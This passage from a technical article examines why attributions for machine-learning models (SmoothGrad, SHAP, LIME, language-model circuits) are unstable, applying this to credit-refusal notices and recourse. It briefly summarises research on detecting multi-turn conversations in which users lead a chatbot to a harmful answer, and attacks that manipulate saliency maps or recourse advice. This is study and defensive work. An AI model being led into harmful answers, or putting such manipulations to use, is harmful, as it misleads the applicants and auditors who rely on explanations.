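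### A diagnostic sequence

The following sequence combines these experiments with the mathematics of the earlier sections. No study has tested it as a whole. It starts from two similar inputs with different attributions, and the checks that need the least computation come first.

| Step | Telling result | Cause it supports | What it leaves undecided |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Rerun each input with about 20 seeds | Runs on one input differ as much as runs on the two inputs | Estimation noise | Whether a smaller real difference exists |
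| 2. Raise the sample count | The difference shrinks towards zero | Estimation noise | Whether the stable answer is biased |
| 3. Vary the smoothing scale or the penalty | A slight increase removes the difference and barely affects the fit to the model | Ill-conditioning, if the target is the trend | Whether the lost detail matters |
| 4. Check outputs and gradients along the path between the inputs | The model's own slope changes as the attribution does | Model sensitivity, if the target is the exact slope | Whether the user needs the exact slope |
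| 5. Swap in another method with the same target | The second method shows no such change | An error in one of the methods | Which method is wrong |
| 6. Retrain the model | Equally accurate models get different attributions | Non-identifiability from the training data | Why one fixed model treats the two inputs differently |

The lender's $\min(u, v)$ model shows how the steps work together. Its two applicants have income sub-scores of 0.499 and 0.501, and both have a savings sub-score of 0.500. If an auditor runs SmoothGrad once for each applicant with 50 samples and $\sigma = 0.05$, each sampled gradient is either $(1, 0)$ or $(0, 1)$, with almost equal probability, so the applicants' income scores typically differ by about 0.1. Rerunning SmoothGrad for one applicant with a new seed produces differences just as large. With 5,000 samples, the noise falls to about 0.01, which is roughly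 the true difference between the smoothed scores, so nearly all of the apparent instability at 50 samples was estimation noise.

The auditor should use different seeds for the two applicants, because shared random draws can hide the noise or exaggerate it. Setting a seed may also leave some randomness uncontrolled, as Hwang and colleagues note about their KernelSHAP runs. Drawing more samples may reduce the noise only slowly, because LIME's weighting can leave just a few samples with much influence on the result.

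If the auditor uses the plain gradient instead, the first two steps change nothing, because the method does not sample. The income score is 1 for one applicant and 0 for the other in every run. A little smoothing removes this jump and changes the output by at most one percentage point, as the section on smoothing showed, so the plain gradient is ill-conditioned for someone who wants the trend. For a method that solves a linear system, the penalty plays the role of smoothing, and the auditor can check the conditioning directly by computing the condition number.

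In the fourth step, the auditor evaluates the model at points $x_t = x + t(x' - x)$ between the two inputs. For the $\min$ model, the output rises smoothly from 0.499 to 0.500, and the gradient flips once, where income and savings are equal. The flip is a real property of the model. Looking only at outputs, as the output-relative metrics do, would miss it. A useful test of the software is whether the slopes add up to the change in output:

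$$f(x') - f(x) = \int_0^1 \nabla f(x_t)\cdot(x' - x)\,dt .$$

A mismatch suggests a jump in the model, too few points along the path or a faulty gradient.

Extending the path beyond the two inputs also helps. On the rippled line, the gradient falls steadily from 2 at $x = 0$ to 0 at $x = 0.0314$, which looks like a lasting change. A path ten times as long covers five full ripples and shows that the slope keeps returning to 2. An auditor without access to gradients can estimate slopes from differences in output, but should try several step sizes because very small steps magnify rounding errors.

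The path check can miss the cause of a change in SHAP or LIME scores, because both methods query the model at altered inputs that may lie far from the path. SHAP scores can differ between two applicants because the model behaves differently on those inputs, even if the path check finds nothing. Researchers can detect this by using the same background cases and feature sets for both applicants and comparing the model's outputs for each set. If SHAP evaluates every set, any difference in the scores comes from differences in these outputs. That difference may still be irrelevant to real applicants if the altered inputs are unrealistic.

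Swapping the attribution method is informative only if the second method estimates the same quantity as the first. The plain gradient and gradient times input do not, so they can disagree even about a simple model, as the linear example shows. It is better to compare SmoothGrad with an average of difference quotients over the same window, and KernelSHAP with an exact Shapley value calculation that uses the same background cases. Two methods that agree may still share a flaw, such as unsuitable background cases.

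Retraining comes last because it replaces the model under investigation. It can show that the data support several explanations, but each model's own attribution may still be exact. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025), which studies circuits (the parts of a network responsible for a task), cautions that high instability is consistent with non-identifiability but does not prove it, because finite samples and approximation errors can also produce instability. The auditor therefore has to repeat the first two steps for each retrained model before concluding that the data cause the differences between them.

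## Tests on language models

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The tests described so far change the input very slightly, for example by making a pixel a little brighter. They don't carry over directly to language models because a word such as "approved" can't be changed by a tiny amount.

One substitute is to add a little noise to the embeddings, the vectors of numbers that the model uses to represent tokens, and compute the attribution again. Researchers can make the noise as small as they like, but a noisy embedding usually doesn't match any token, so the test measures stability on inputs that nobody could type. The other substitute is to paraphrase the text. Paraphrases are realistic, but there is no natural way to measure how much they change the text. The two versions may also have different numbers of tokens, so researchers have to decide which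 scores to compare.

A paraphrase can also change the model's computation. "The bank rejected Alice" and "Alice was rejected by the bank" mean the same, but the second reverses the order of Alice and the bank and adds "was" and "by". If the attribution changes, the method may be at fault, or the model may process the two sentences differently. A test should at least compare the model's outputs for the two versions. If the outputs differ, the two attributions explain different predictions, but even if they match, the computation behind them may differ, as in the bull mastiff image example.

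### Noise and paraphrases

In *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)*, Pramanik, Bastian and colleagues (2026) ran both kinds of test on their own method. HETA scores how much each earlier token contributed to the next token the model produces. It combines three measures: how much attention flows from the token to the prediction, how strongly the log-probability curves as the token's embedding moves, and how much the predicted distribution changes when the token is masked.

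The tests used Phi-3 Medium, a model with 14 billion parameters, on short stories with questions about why a character did something. The noise test perturbed the embeddings repeatedly and averaged the standard deviation of the tokens' scores. The paraphrase test rewrote active sentences as passive ones or the reverse, matched the tokens, and computed the rank correlation between the two sets of scores.

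| Version of HETA | Variation under noise | Active/passive correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 0.025 | 0.91 |
| Attention flow only | 0.031 | 0.72 |
| Curvature only | 0.087 | 0.54 |
| Masking only | 0.022 | 0.70 |

Swapping two neighbours in a ranking of five tokens gives a correlation of 0.90, so 0.91 is close agreement. The noise column is harder to interpret because a standard deviation depends on the scale of the scores, and the ingredients have different units. Curvature is still plausibly the most sensitive to noise, because it is a second derivative and differentiating twice magnifies ripples more than differentiating once. Pramanik and colleagues write that dropping the curvature term notably increases the sensitivity to noise, but the masking-only version has the lowest figure in the table. They report only that the spread between runs is below 0.04, which could account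 for most of these differences.

Neither test, as described, checks whether the model's prediction changed. The formula for the active/passive test even allows the explained token to differ between the two versions. The low correlation for curvature could therefore come from the model, the method or both.

They also varied the settings that control how randomly the model picks its words. HETA's average quality scores changed by less than 1 percent, while the other methods' scores typically changed by 2 to 5 percent. These averages are weak evidence about the stability of individual attributions, because an average can stay constant while the attributions change.

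A second paraphrase test concerns conversations in which a user leads a chatbot to a harmful answer over several messages. In *Beyond Unsafe Detection*, Subramanian, Islam and Khan (2026) trained a model, MTAG-Probe, to mark the user messages (turns) and the passages within them (spans) that led to the unsafe answer. They produced the labels largely by replacing a message or passage with neutral text and letting the chatbot answer again. If the unsafe score fell by at least 0.40, they counted the original text as strong evidence.

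They then paraphrased every user message and scored the probe against the original labels. The F1 score combines precision and recall and has a maximum of 100.

| Measure | Original wording | Paraphrased |
|---|---|---|
| F1 for turns | 61.9 | 46.9 |
| F1 for spans | 91.4 | 88.0 |
| Conversations without labelled evidence where the probe marked some | 26.6% | 27.0% |

Turn scores before and after paraphrasing had an average rank correlation of only 0.419. Subramanian and colleagues conclude that choosing the right turns is more sensitive to wording than finding the right passage within a turn. The result for passages rests on span F1, which can be high even for a poor method. In a related comparison on the same test data, 82.4 percent of the scored characters counted as evidence. At that rate, a rule that marked everything would get a span F1 of about 90.

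In this test, the researchers copied the chatbot's old answers into the paraphrased conversations without checking whether it would still have given the harmful answer. If a paraphrase made a manipulative message harmless, the old label would be wrong, and the probe's score would drop for correctly changing its prediction. The probe is also a model, so it may react to the new wording even where the chatbot treats both versions alike.

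Another experiment in the same paper did regenerate the answers. After the researchers deleted the 15 percent of user words that the probe ranked highest, 84.3 percent of the unsafe final answers became safe, compared with 49.5 percent after random deletions. The marked text, in its original wording, therefore affected the chatbot's answers. But the outcome was unsteady even without deletions. Of 182 test conversations labelled unsafe, only 99 ended in an unsafe answer when replayed unedited, according to the judge model used to build the data, and only 51 according to another judge. Some original labels were probably wrong, since both human annotators confirmed only 117 of them. A better paraphrase test would regenerate the answers and compare the paraphrased replays with unedited ones.

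### Circuits and how much they vary

Researchers also explain language models through circuits, the internal components and connections responsible for a particular behaviour. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) presents circuits as a way to describe how components work together across layers, which studying activations in isolation leaves out.

Suppose the prompt is "The war lasted from 1732 to 17", which a good model continues with a number above 32. To find the circuit, researchers also run the model on a corrupted prompt with a different year. For each connection, they insert its value from the corrupted run into the original run and measure how much the output changes. They average this score over many prompts and keep the connections with the highest scores. Exact scoring needs separate runs for every connection, so researchers often estimate a connection's score by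 multiplying the gradient by the difference between its values in the two runs.

*Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* compares exact scores with those from the gradient shortcut on GPT-2 small, an early language model. Across prompts, the standard deviation of a connection's exact score was often about half its average. Exact scores have no approximation error, so this variation means the connection matters more for some prompts than for others. With the gradient shortcut, the standard deviation often exceeded the average, because the shortcut generally shrinks both numbers but shrinks the average more.

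The average can still be precise despite such variation. If the standard deviation equals the average, 100 prompts give a standard error of 10 percent of the average. The problem arises at the selection step, where a tiny change can add or remove a connection near the cut-off for the circuit.

The researchers tested GPT-2 small and two versions of Llama with about a billion parameters each. Overlap is the Jaccard index between the connections of two circuits, the same measure used for LIME's selected features. Circuit error is the share of prompts on which the circuit alone gives a different answer from the full model.

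| Change to the prompts | Average overlap | Average circuit error |
|---|---|---|
| Resampling the same set with replacement | 0.56 | 0.44 |
| New sets from the same source | 0.79 | 0.30 |
| Paraphrasing | 0.80 | 0.15 |

The researchers infer that the general mechanism is more robust than the individual connections. This is doubtful because new sets also contain sampling noise and should vary at least as much as resampled sets of the same size. The paraphrase row also omits one of the three tasks, subject–verb agreement, on which circuits in one Llama model had errors of about 0.75. Circuit error compares the circuit with the full model, so it doesn't measure whether the full model's answers changed with the wording.

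Changing the settings had a larger effect. For the task with years, one configuration produced a circuit of 28 connections in a Llama model and another produced one of 10. Both had an error of about 0.2, yet their overlap was 0.086, meaning they shared three connections. If the smaller circuit had been entirely inside the larger one, the overlap would have been 0.36. On a task about which of two people receives something, every configuration had an error of at least 0.69. None of those circuits reproduces the behaviour, so their disagreement is poor evidence that several valid circuits exist.

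In a further test on GPT-2 small, the researchers corrupted prompts by adding noise to the embeddings, with amplitudes from 0.01 to 5. The circuits changed with the amplitude, and their overlap was most erratic around 0.2. The amplitude acts like the smoothing scale $\sigma$, so circuits found at different amplitudes explain the model's response to different amounts of noise.

The paper tentatively proposes calling a circuit stable only if its average overlap exceeds 0.8 over at least 100 resamples. The average of 0.56 is well below that threshold. The Llama models varied more than GPT-2 small, which suggests that stability may be worse in larger models, but two versions of one small model are not enough to establish a trend.

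### Why several circuits can fit

Redundancy is one reason that different circuits can explain the same behaviour. Suppose two components $a$ and $b$ both compute the same number between 0 and 1, and the output is $\max(a, b)$. A circuit that contains only $a$ or only $b$ reproduces the output perfectly. A test that sets one component at a time to zero gives both a score of zero, because the other still supplies the number. Anyone with access to the network can see both components, so the ambiguity comes from the usual requirement that a circuit reproduce the behaviour, which either circuit meets.

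Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, counted such alternatives in networks small enough to search exhaustively. One network had two hidden layers of three units and computed XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. They found 85 sub-networks in it that computed XOR perfectly on their own. On average, the units of each sub-network could be consistently read as logic gates in more than 500 ways. They also started from two candidate algorithms and searched for places where the network might implement them. Both algorithms matched the network perfectly, in 159 ways altogether.

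The figure of 85 somewhat exaggerates the problem, since two circuits count as different even if they differ by one dispensable connection. The perfect match with two different algorithms is stronger evidence. As the layers grew from two to five units, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000. Training a network on several tasks at once reduced the number, up to about four tasks, perhaps because less of the network was redundant. Méloux and colleagues acknowledge that none of these networks were language models, but say that anyone who expects the problem to disappear at larger scale has to show why.

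They also discuss a pragmatic reply, that uniqueness doesn't matter as long as an explanation predicts the model's behaviour or helps to control it. This seems right for prediction, since either component in the example above predicts the output. But an engineer who disables $a$ to remove the behaviour will fail, because $b$ still produces it. Neither single-component circuit is adequate for control, so a clear purpose can rule out some explanations that would be acceptable if they only had to reproduce the behaviour.

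Researchers can settle other cases by testing the model on new inputs. In *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026) imagine a translation model with a neuron that makes it choose a masculine word for "doctor" in Spanish. If all the doctors in the data are men and all the men are doctors, the neuron may represent "doctor" or "male", and only the first reading implies bias. Testing the model on sentences about female doctors, or about men who aren't doctors, can show which reading is correct. Lee and colleagues want such claims to be reproducible across runs and robust to perturbations before anyone uses them to evaluate a model.

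### Training models for valid attributions

According to Srinivas, a model can have multiple internal explanations because training rewards correct outputs but doesn't constrain the internals. For example, suppose a hidden layer has two units that hold $u$ and $v$, and the network outputs $2u$. The first unit gets all the credit. An equivalent network could instead hold $a = u + v$ and $b = u - v$ and output $a + b$, which is also $2u$. For $u = 0.5$ and $v = 0.4$, its units contribute 0.9 and 0.1, although the two networks give the same output for every input.

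Some researchers reply that functions such as ReLU, which act on each unit separately, favour particular units. Srinivas considers it risky to rely on structure that arises by accident and proposes to impose it during training, through smoothness constraints or the architecture. It is still unclear which constraints work best. As with yearly and monthly income, smoothness alone would not settle the example, because something also has to determine what the units stand for.

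Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, build this into an eight-billion-parameter model, Steerling-8B. They set two conditions for a faithful attribution. Agreement means the scores predict an intervention's effect to within a stated tolerance. Validity means training has prepared the model for that kind of intervention.

To meet the second condition for input tokens, they train the model to restore randomly masked tokens. Masking a token to measure its importance then produces a kind of input the model already knows. For internal explanations, they route the prediction through about 33,000 named concepts, so that the logit of each possible token $y$ is a sum:

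$$\ell_y = \sum_c \phi_c(y) + \rho(y).$$

Here $\phi_c(y)$ is the contribution of concept $c$, and $\rho(y)$ is the part that no concept explains. The sum is exact because the last step of the model is linear. Further training penalties tie the concepts to their labels and keep the unexplained part from dominating the sum.

This requires concept labels for more than a trillion tokens of text, and an automated system supplied them. The concept module takes up 4 percent of the model's parameters. In training runs across three orders of magnitude of compute, Madsen and colleagues found a small penalty in how performance scales, and it did not grow with size, while their measures of interpretability improved. Steerling-8B came within about 10 percent of the average benchmark score of similar open models that had used 2 to 16 times as much compute. Because the compute differs so much, that comparison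 cannot isolate the effect of interpretability on performance, so the controlled training runs are better evidence.

The construction guarantees less than "valid" may suggest, because the sum is exact only from the concepts onwards. The network that computes the concepts from the text can still react sharply to a paraphrase. A label may also describe its concept incompletely. Madsen and colleagues give the example of a "sports" concept that carries hidden information about gender. Masking input tokens one at a time misses redundancy, as it does with $\max(a, b)$. If two sentences state the same fact, removing either may change nothing. All logits can shift together without changing any probability, so contributions to a single logit are ambiguous, and it is safer to compare the contributions to two competing tokens.

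A fixed list of concepts makes retrained models easier to compare. Two retrained models may still rely on different concepts for the same answer, but a user can see which concepts each one uses, whereas the hidden units of two ordinary networks have no shared labels.

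## When stable explanations should be demanded

A fixed list of concepts lets users compare two models' explanations, but it doesn't determine whether those explanations should agree. Hancox-Li (2020) argues in *Robustness in Machine Learning Explanations* that stability matters to the extent that people want explanations to reveal real patterns in the world.

### Stability as evidence of a real pattern

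The argument comes from the philosophy of science. A result is more credible when several partly independent methods lead to it, because it is wrong only if all of them are wrong. If three independent methods each err one time in five, all three err together 0.8 percent of the time. Hancox-Li treats an explanation as such a result and each equally accurate model as a method of reaching it.

Equally accurate models often rely on different features. Hancox-Li cites work by Dong and Rudin on the criminal records behind COMPAS, a tool that predicts reoffending. Among models of nearly equal accuracy, those that gave more importance to race gave less to criminal history. If one of these models makes little use of race, that is only weak evidence that race is unimportant in the data.

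Agreement between models is weaker evidence than the multiplication suggests, because models trained on the same data share its errors. Hancox-Li leaves open how far such models count as independent. Agreement can mislead even when the data are perfect. In the blood pressure example by Haufe and colleagues, every accurate linear model has the gradient $(1, 1)$, yet age alone carries no information about the disease. A claim about the world therefore needs more support than agreement between good models, though disagreement between them is a reason to withhold it.

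### Faithfulness to one model

The opposing view is that an explanation only has to describe its own model accurately. If an applicant was refused on the basis of one model, it doesn't matter to that decision that a hundred unused models would have yielded different explanations. Hancox-Li accepts this when the audience is data scientists, who know that developers pick one model out of many. But Hancox-Li calls giving a refused applicant a single explanation a form of miseducation, because people tend to hear it as a justification and expect justifications to rest on real patterns.

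Replacing the explanation of the lender's model with an average over all the candidate models would not help much, because the average may not describe the model that made the decision. The lender can justify its choice of model separately, with evidence about accuracy and the alternatives.

Requiring faithful explanations leaves one problem unsolved, which Hancox-Li calls a moral hazard. A lender with many equally accurate models can choose the one whose explanation looks best. A test of faithfulness cannot detect this choice, because the explanation may be perfectly faithful to the chosen model. Hancox-Li cites an experiment by Lakkaraju and Bastani that used several explanations of one model that advises on bail. All of them matched the model about equally well, but people who considered race and gender inappropriate factors found the explanations that omitted them much more acceptable.

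That experiment varied the explanation of one model, but a lender can also choose between models. Switching to a model that doesn't use gender changes how the lender decides, possibly for the better. The risk is greatest when other features stand in for gender, so that the new model makes the same decisions but its explanations look more acceptable. An auditor can check for this by comparing the candidate models' decisions, provided the lender has kept the models it rejected. Hancox-Li also wants accountability to cover the development process as well as the finished model.

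Faithfulness also can't be measured until we know what the explanation is for. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) shows that common measures can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders. One measure, sufficiency, tests whether the named features alone preserve the prediction, while another, comprehensiveness, tests whether removing them changes it. In the earlier example, the applicant has both a high income and high savings, and either would be enough for approval. The explanation "income" therefore passes the sufficiency test but fails the comprehensiveness test. It is faithful if it is meant to show that income was enough for approval, but not if it is meant to show that income was necessary.

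Schuster and Boge (2025), in *How can we trust opaque systems?*, limit the demand for stability by requiring that a method give different explanations for different cases as well as similar explanations for similar ones. If a tiny change to an input flips the prediction but leaves the explanation the same, the explanation conceals the model's weakness. They cite experiments in which most saliency methods produced strikingly similar maps for trained networks and for untrained copies with random weights.

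Their first condition is still too strict for some uses. It defines similarity by inputs and outputs, so the bull mastiff maps would count against the method even if both exactly described a gradient that had changed direction.

### Is the forecast usable?

Breeden (2025) argues in *How Understanding Forecast Uncertainty Resolves the Explainability Problem in Machine Learning Models* that explanations are unstable where the forecast itself is uncertain. On this view, a lender should check whether a forecast is usable before trying to explain it. If it is usable, a local explanation will be stable enough. If it isn't, there is no point in explaining it, and the lender should fall back on a simpler model such as a logistic regression.

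Breeden measures uncertainty in two ways. The first, which the paper calls conformal uncertainty, is the spread (standard deviation) of the model's outputs when small random changes with standard deviation $\sigma$ are added to the input. The second is the typical error of a LIME-style linear fit around the input. There are three main measures of instability:

- the length of the fitted slope vector, which Breeden calls the Lipschitz measure
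- the variance of the slopes fitted in several neighbourhoods, divided by their mean squared length (the "Hessian magnitude")
- the overlap between the top features of repeated local fits, where a high value means stability

The tests used four artificial functions with independent, normally distributed inputs. One combined waves with a steep step, one rippled outwards from the origin, one summed sigmoid curves like a simple neural network, and one was piecewise linear. Breeden computed these correlations across sampled inputs:

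| Function | Slope length and output spread | Slope variance and log of linear-fit error | Top-feature overlap and output spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waves | 0.9998 | 0.986 | 0.09 |
| Radial ripples | 0.9999 | 0.978 | 0.30 |
| Sigmoids | 0.9993 | 0.952 | 0.07 |
| Piecewise linear | 0.9958 | 0.992 | 0.09 |

The near-perfect correlations in the first column are almost automatic because slope length and output spread both measure how steep the model is. Breeden shows that, for small changes, the spread of the outputs is approximately $\sigma\|\nabla f(x)\|$. A steep model can still have stable explanations. The model $f(x) = 10x$ has ten times the slope length and output spread of $f(x) = x$, but its explanation is the same at every input.

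The second column is more informative because both of its measures respond to curvature. The third concerns the top-ranked features, which are what an applicant would notice. Its correlations with uncertainty are all slightly positive. They would be clearly negative if Breeden's thesis held for this measure, because overlap would fall as uncertainty rose. The correlations with linear-fit error range from −0.19 to 0.07.

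Neither measure of uncertainty uses outcomes, so neither shows whether the forecasts are right. In a region without training data, a model might give everyone a default risk of 30 percent. Its output spread would be zero and its explanation perfectly stable, but 30 percent could be far from the actual default rate.

Forecasts can be usable at the boundaries of piecewise linear models, and the $\min(u, v)$ model is an example. At the kink, where the gradient flips, the spread of its outputs is $0.83\sigma$, compared with $\sigma$ far from the kink. By this measure, the forecast is slightly more certain where the explanation is least stable. The linear-fit error rises at the kink, but with $\sigma = 0.01$ it is about 0.4 percentage points, which many lenders would accept.

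Other evidence also conflicts with the rule. Hwang and colleagues found unstable SHAP rankings for predictions as confident as Alice's 94 percent, and the attacks by Dombrowski and colleagues replaced saliency maps while barely changing the outputs. All of these cases would have passed a check on the forecast. The instability in Alice's explanation came from SHAP's sampling, not from the forecast.

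Breeden also describes the test functions as extremely nonlinear compared with a typical credit model. He left out public mortgage data because it had too little nonlinearity to be interesting. If real credit models are that close to linear, the instability in these simulations may be rare in lending.

Checking the forecast first is still sensible, as long as lenders check it against real outcomes and test the explanation separately. The fallback can also make explanations unstable, because two nearly identical applicants on either side of the uncertainty threshold would be assessed by different models and could get different reasons.

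### The sign of income in a credit model

A recent credit-risk study shows how easily a statistic about attributions can pass for evidence of instability. Pratama and Tseng (2026), in *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives*, trained a combination of four boosted-tree models and a neural network on a public dataset of 32,581 loan applications. They computed SHAP scores for 100 test applicants and recorded how often each feature had its more common sign:

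| Feature | Share of applicants with the usual sign |
|---|---|
| Loan as a share of income | 79% |
| Loan grade | 76% |
| Renting a home | 63% |
| Loan amount | 59% |
| Income | 53% |

Pratama and Tseng describe the sign for income as close to a coin flip, but their 53 percent figure comes from 100 different people, each counted once. It does not show that rerunning SHAP for the same person or slightly altering an application changes the sign.

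A perfectly stable rule can produce the same figure. In a linear model with weight $w$ on income, the SHAP score for income is

$$\phi = w\,(\text{income} - \text{average income}).$$

Suppose every extra 1,000 of income lowers the predicted risk of default by 0.1 percentage points, and the average income is 60,000. Income gets a score of +1 point for an applicant who earns 50,000 and −1 for one who earns 70,000, even though the model treats income identically in both cases. If about half of the applicants earn less than the average, the more common sign will appear in about half of the cases.

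Pratama and Tseng offer another harmless explanation for part of the variation, that income has a different effect when the loan is large. The data also make attribution ambiguous, because the model receives income, the loan amount and the loan amount divided by income. SHAP changes one of these while holding the other two fixed, which describes an applicant who could not exist, so the separate score for income may have little to do with the effect of earning more.

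Further checks would separate these possibilities. Plotting the score against income would show whether the sign changes once, near the average, as in the linear model. If people with nearly equal incomes have mixed signs, interactions or noise must be the cause. Rerunning SHAP about 20 times for each person would measure the noise. Scoring the three related fields as one group would remove the ambiguity in how the score is divided among them.

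Separate evidence suggests that the model itself is sensitive. When Pratama and Tseng perturbed the inputs at a strength of 0.01, the predicted risk moved by 7.8 percentage points on average and by as much as 33. If attributions differ between similar applicants here, the model's sensitivity may well be the cause.

The clearest failure in the study involved a stable explanation. Pratama and Tseng had a small language model write a rationale for the loan officer from the main attributions. In the case they checked, an applicant with an income of 92,000 wanted to borrow 92,000, and the predicted risk of default was 94 percent. The loan amount had by far the largest attribution score, but the rationale omitted it. The reasons listed for the high risk were instead the applicant's age, income and plan to fund a venture, all of which had lowered the predicted risk.

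The language model always output its most likely next word, so it would write the same wrong text every time. Pratama and Tseng suspect that unstable signs contributed, but the prompt stated the direction of each main factor for this applicant, so the error arose when the model turned the factors into prose. They recommend automatic checks that the text names only factors from the prompt, gives each the right direction and includes the largest one. They audited a single case, so the study doesn't show how often such errors occur.

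### What US lenders must disclose

In the United States, refused applicants have a right to the principal reasons for the refusal. The duty comes from the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its implementing rule, Regulation B. The official commentary, the CFPB's *Comment for 1002.9*, comes from the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau and sets these conditions:

- The reasons must "relate to and accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored".
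- A lender that uses a scoring system may not leave out any factor that was a principal reason, even if its connection with creditworthiness is unclear to the applicant.
- There is no fixed number of reasons, but more than four are unlikely to help.
- The lender need not explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant. "Length of residence" is enough.

The commentary does not require reasons to be stable, either across similar applicants or after the model is retrained. It also does not prescribe a single method for choosing them. One acceptable method is to find the factors on which the applicant falls furthest below the average of people who scored at or just above the pass mark. Another is to make the same comparison with the average of all applicants.

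These two methods can disagree. Suppose an applicant scores 20 points for income and 15 for credit history. If people near the pass mark average 30 and 22, the shortfalls are 10 and 7, and income ranks first. If all applicants average 32 and 30, the shortfalls are 12 and 15, and credit history ranks first. Both rankings are correct, because they compare the applicant with different groups.

Requiring accurate reasons can still rule out some instability. If two runs of SHAP on the same model and application produce different lists, at least one list may omit a principal reason. The rationale that cited the applicant's income and left out the loan amount would also be hard to reconcile with the commentary. Unstable signs matter less because a notice need not state whether a factor helped or hurt the applicant, although a factor that helped is not a reason for refusal.

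Under another comment, a lender that combines a scoring system with human judgement must take its reasons from the part that the applicant failed. By analogy, a lender that refuses someone based on Breeden's fallback model should take the reasons from that model.

On May 12, 2025, the CFPB withdrew a 2022 circular on credit refusals based on complex algorithms, which is listed in its *Withdrawn Guidance*. A rule in force since July 21, 2026 removed the "effects test", under which a practice could count as discriminatory because of its results. The rule also narrowed the ban on discouraging applicants and added conditions for special-purpose credit programs, according to *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B*, a summary by the law firm Cooley. Shanklin and colleagues note that the duty to give accurate reasons remains.

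### Four purposes

How reasonable it is to demand each of the three kinds of stability depends on the use. The comparison below is a judgement based on the evidence in this and earlier sections, and no regulator has adopted it.

| Purpose | Same result with a new seed? | Same result after retraining? | Similar result for similar inputs? | What to report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finding patterns in data | Yes | Yes, across equally accurate models | Yes, within measurement error | A range for each feature |
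| Debugging or auditing a model | Yes | No | No | Exact scores, with a warning about sharp changes nearby |
| Giving reasons for a refusal | Yes | No | Only where the model behaves alike | All nearly tied reasons, with related features grouped |
| Giving recourse | Yes | Yes, for as long as the advice applies | Similar effort, possibly in another direction | Several options, with their costs and an end date |

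The seed column has the same entry in every row because estimation noise contains no information about the model or the world. If removing the noise would take more samples than is practical, the user should report the spread between runs.

A researcher who uses models to find patterns, such as what drives reoffending, should train many models of similar accuracy and report how much each feature's importance varies among them. Hancox-Li recommends summaries of this kind. In the COMPAS data, an average alone could make race and criminal history both look moderately important, when models that rely more on one rely less on the other. A plot of the two importances, with one point per model, would show this. It is also fair to demand that explanations stay stable when inputs change by less than the measurement error. If a finding about blood pressure reverses when the readings shift within the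 instrument's error, the data can't support it.

**Debugging and auditing.** The explanation should describe one particular model, including its faults. Requiring similar explanations for similar inputs would favour methods that smooth away sharp corners like the one in the $\min$ model. Requiring stability after retraining could favour methods that miss real changes in the model. Such missed changes might explain the high heatmap overlap in the chest X-ray study by Elangovan and Ting. It is better to report the exact attribution next to a smoothed one, state the smoothing scale, and warn the reader where the two differ.

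Hancox-Li distinguishes between two goals of debugging. An accurate description of a model is enough to check that it computes what its developers intended. But to improve its predictions, developers need to know which patterns will hold in new data, so explanations must meet the stricter demands for finding patterns.

A lender's refusal notice should describe the model that made the decision, so its reasons shouldn't be judged by whether they match those from retrained models. Similar applicants may also deserve different reasons, as do the two on either side of the kink in the $\min$ model. When two factors are nearly tied, the lender can name both.

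Even when scores are exact and stable, a notice based on them can omit the most useful reason. Shanklin and colleagues examine a procedure from researchers at the bank Wells Fargo, which uses Shapley values to divide the difference between a refused applicant and an approved reference profile. In their example, a short credit history and high use of existing credit add 4 to the log-odds of default, but only when they occur together. Late payments add 3 and recent credit inquiries add 2.5. The method assigns 2 to each factor in the pair, so a notice with two reasons names late payments and inquiries. But correcting either factor in the pair would lower the log-odds by 4, more than correcting either of the named factors. If the record of credit use contained an error, the notice would give the applicant no reason to check it.

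This matters because the notices have two purposes. A 2023 CFPB circular, since withdrawn, described them as a tool against discrimination and a way for people to improve their credit or correct a lender's mistakes. Dividing joint effects reasonably describes the basis of the decision, but it may serve the second purpose badly. Shanklin and colleagues don't propose a replacement, because effects of single changes have the opposite weakness. If either of two faults triggers the same penalty, correcting only one changes nothing, so neither would appear in the notice. A lender could report such pairs together.

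Recourse advice has to work when the applicant returns, perhaps a year later, so stability after retraining matters more for recourse than for a notice. *A Survey on the Robustness of Feature Importance and Counterfactual Explanations* (Mishra, Dutta and colleagues, 2021) describes an applicant who raises their income by the recommended 10,000, only for a new model to refuse them again.

The usual search for recourse looks for a changed application $x'$ that the model accepts and that lies close to the original $x$. A method called ROAR, which the survey describes, also guards against changes to the model's parameters $\theta$. In simplified form, it solves

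$$\min_{x'}\;\max_{\|\delta\| \le r}\;\big(f_{\theta+\delta}(x') - 1\big)^2 + d(x, x'),$$

where an output of 1 means approval, $d$ measures the applicant's effort, and $r$ limits how far the parameters may move. The inner step finds the worst nearby model, and the outer step finds a change that this model would still accept. The added safety costs effort. If the income threshold is 50,000, an applicant who earns 45,000 needs 5,000 more. Advice to earn 7,000 more would also survive a rise in the threshold to 52,000. A lender could avoid imposing this cost by promising to honour the original advice until a stated date.

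Similar applicants need not receive similar directions. The theorem by Fokkema and colleagues shows that useful advice must sometimes jump, so a lender should offer more than one option where several exist. But the least effort needed cannot jump. Let $c(x)$ be the distance from $x$ to the nearest accepted application. The second of two applicants can always move to the first one's position and follow the same advice from there, so

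$$|c(x) - c(x')| \le \|x - x'\| .$$

This assumes that $c$ measures effort as an ordinary distance and that both people can change the same features. If two applicants' incomes differ by 100 and their applications are otherwise identical, the extra income they need can't differ by more than 100. A lender that tells one to earn 5,000 more and the other 20,000 more has given at least one of them worse advice than necessary.

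Mishra and colleagues describe an attack that exploits this kind of failure. The attacker trains the model so that the search for recourse gets stuck at different solutions for nearly identical people, and some groups receive much more demanding advice than others. An auditor can look for the attack by comparing the recommended effort across pairs of similar applicants and testing whether changes that require less effort would also alter the model's decision.
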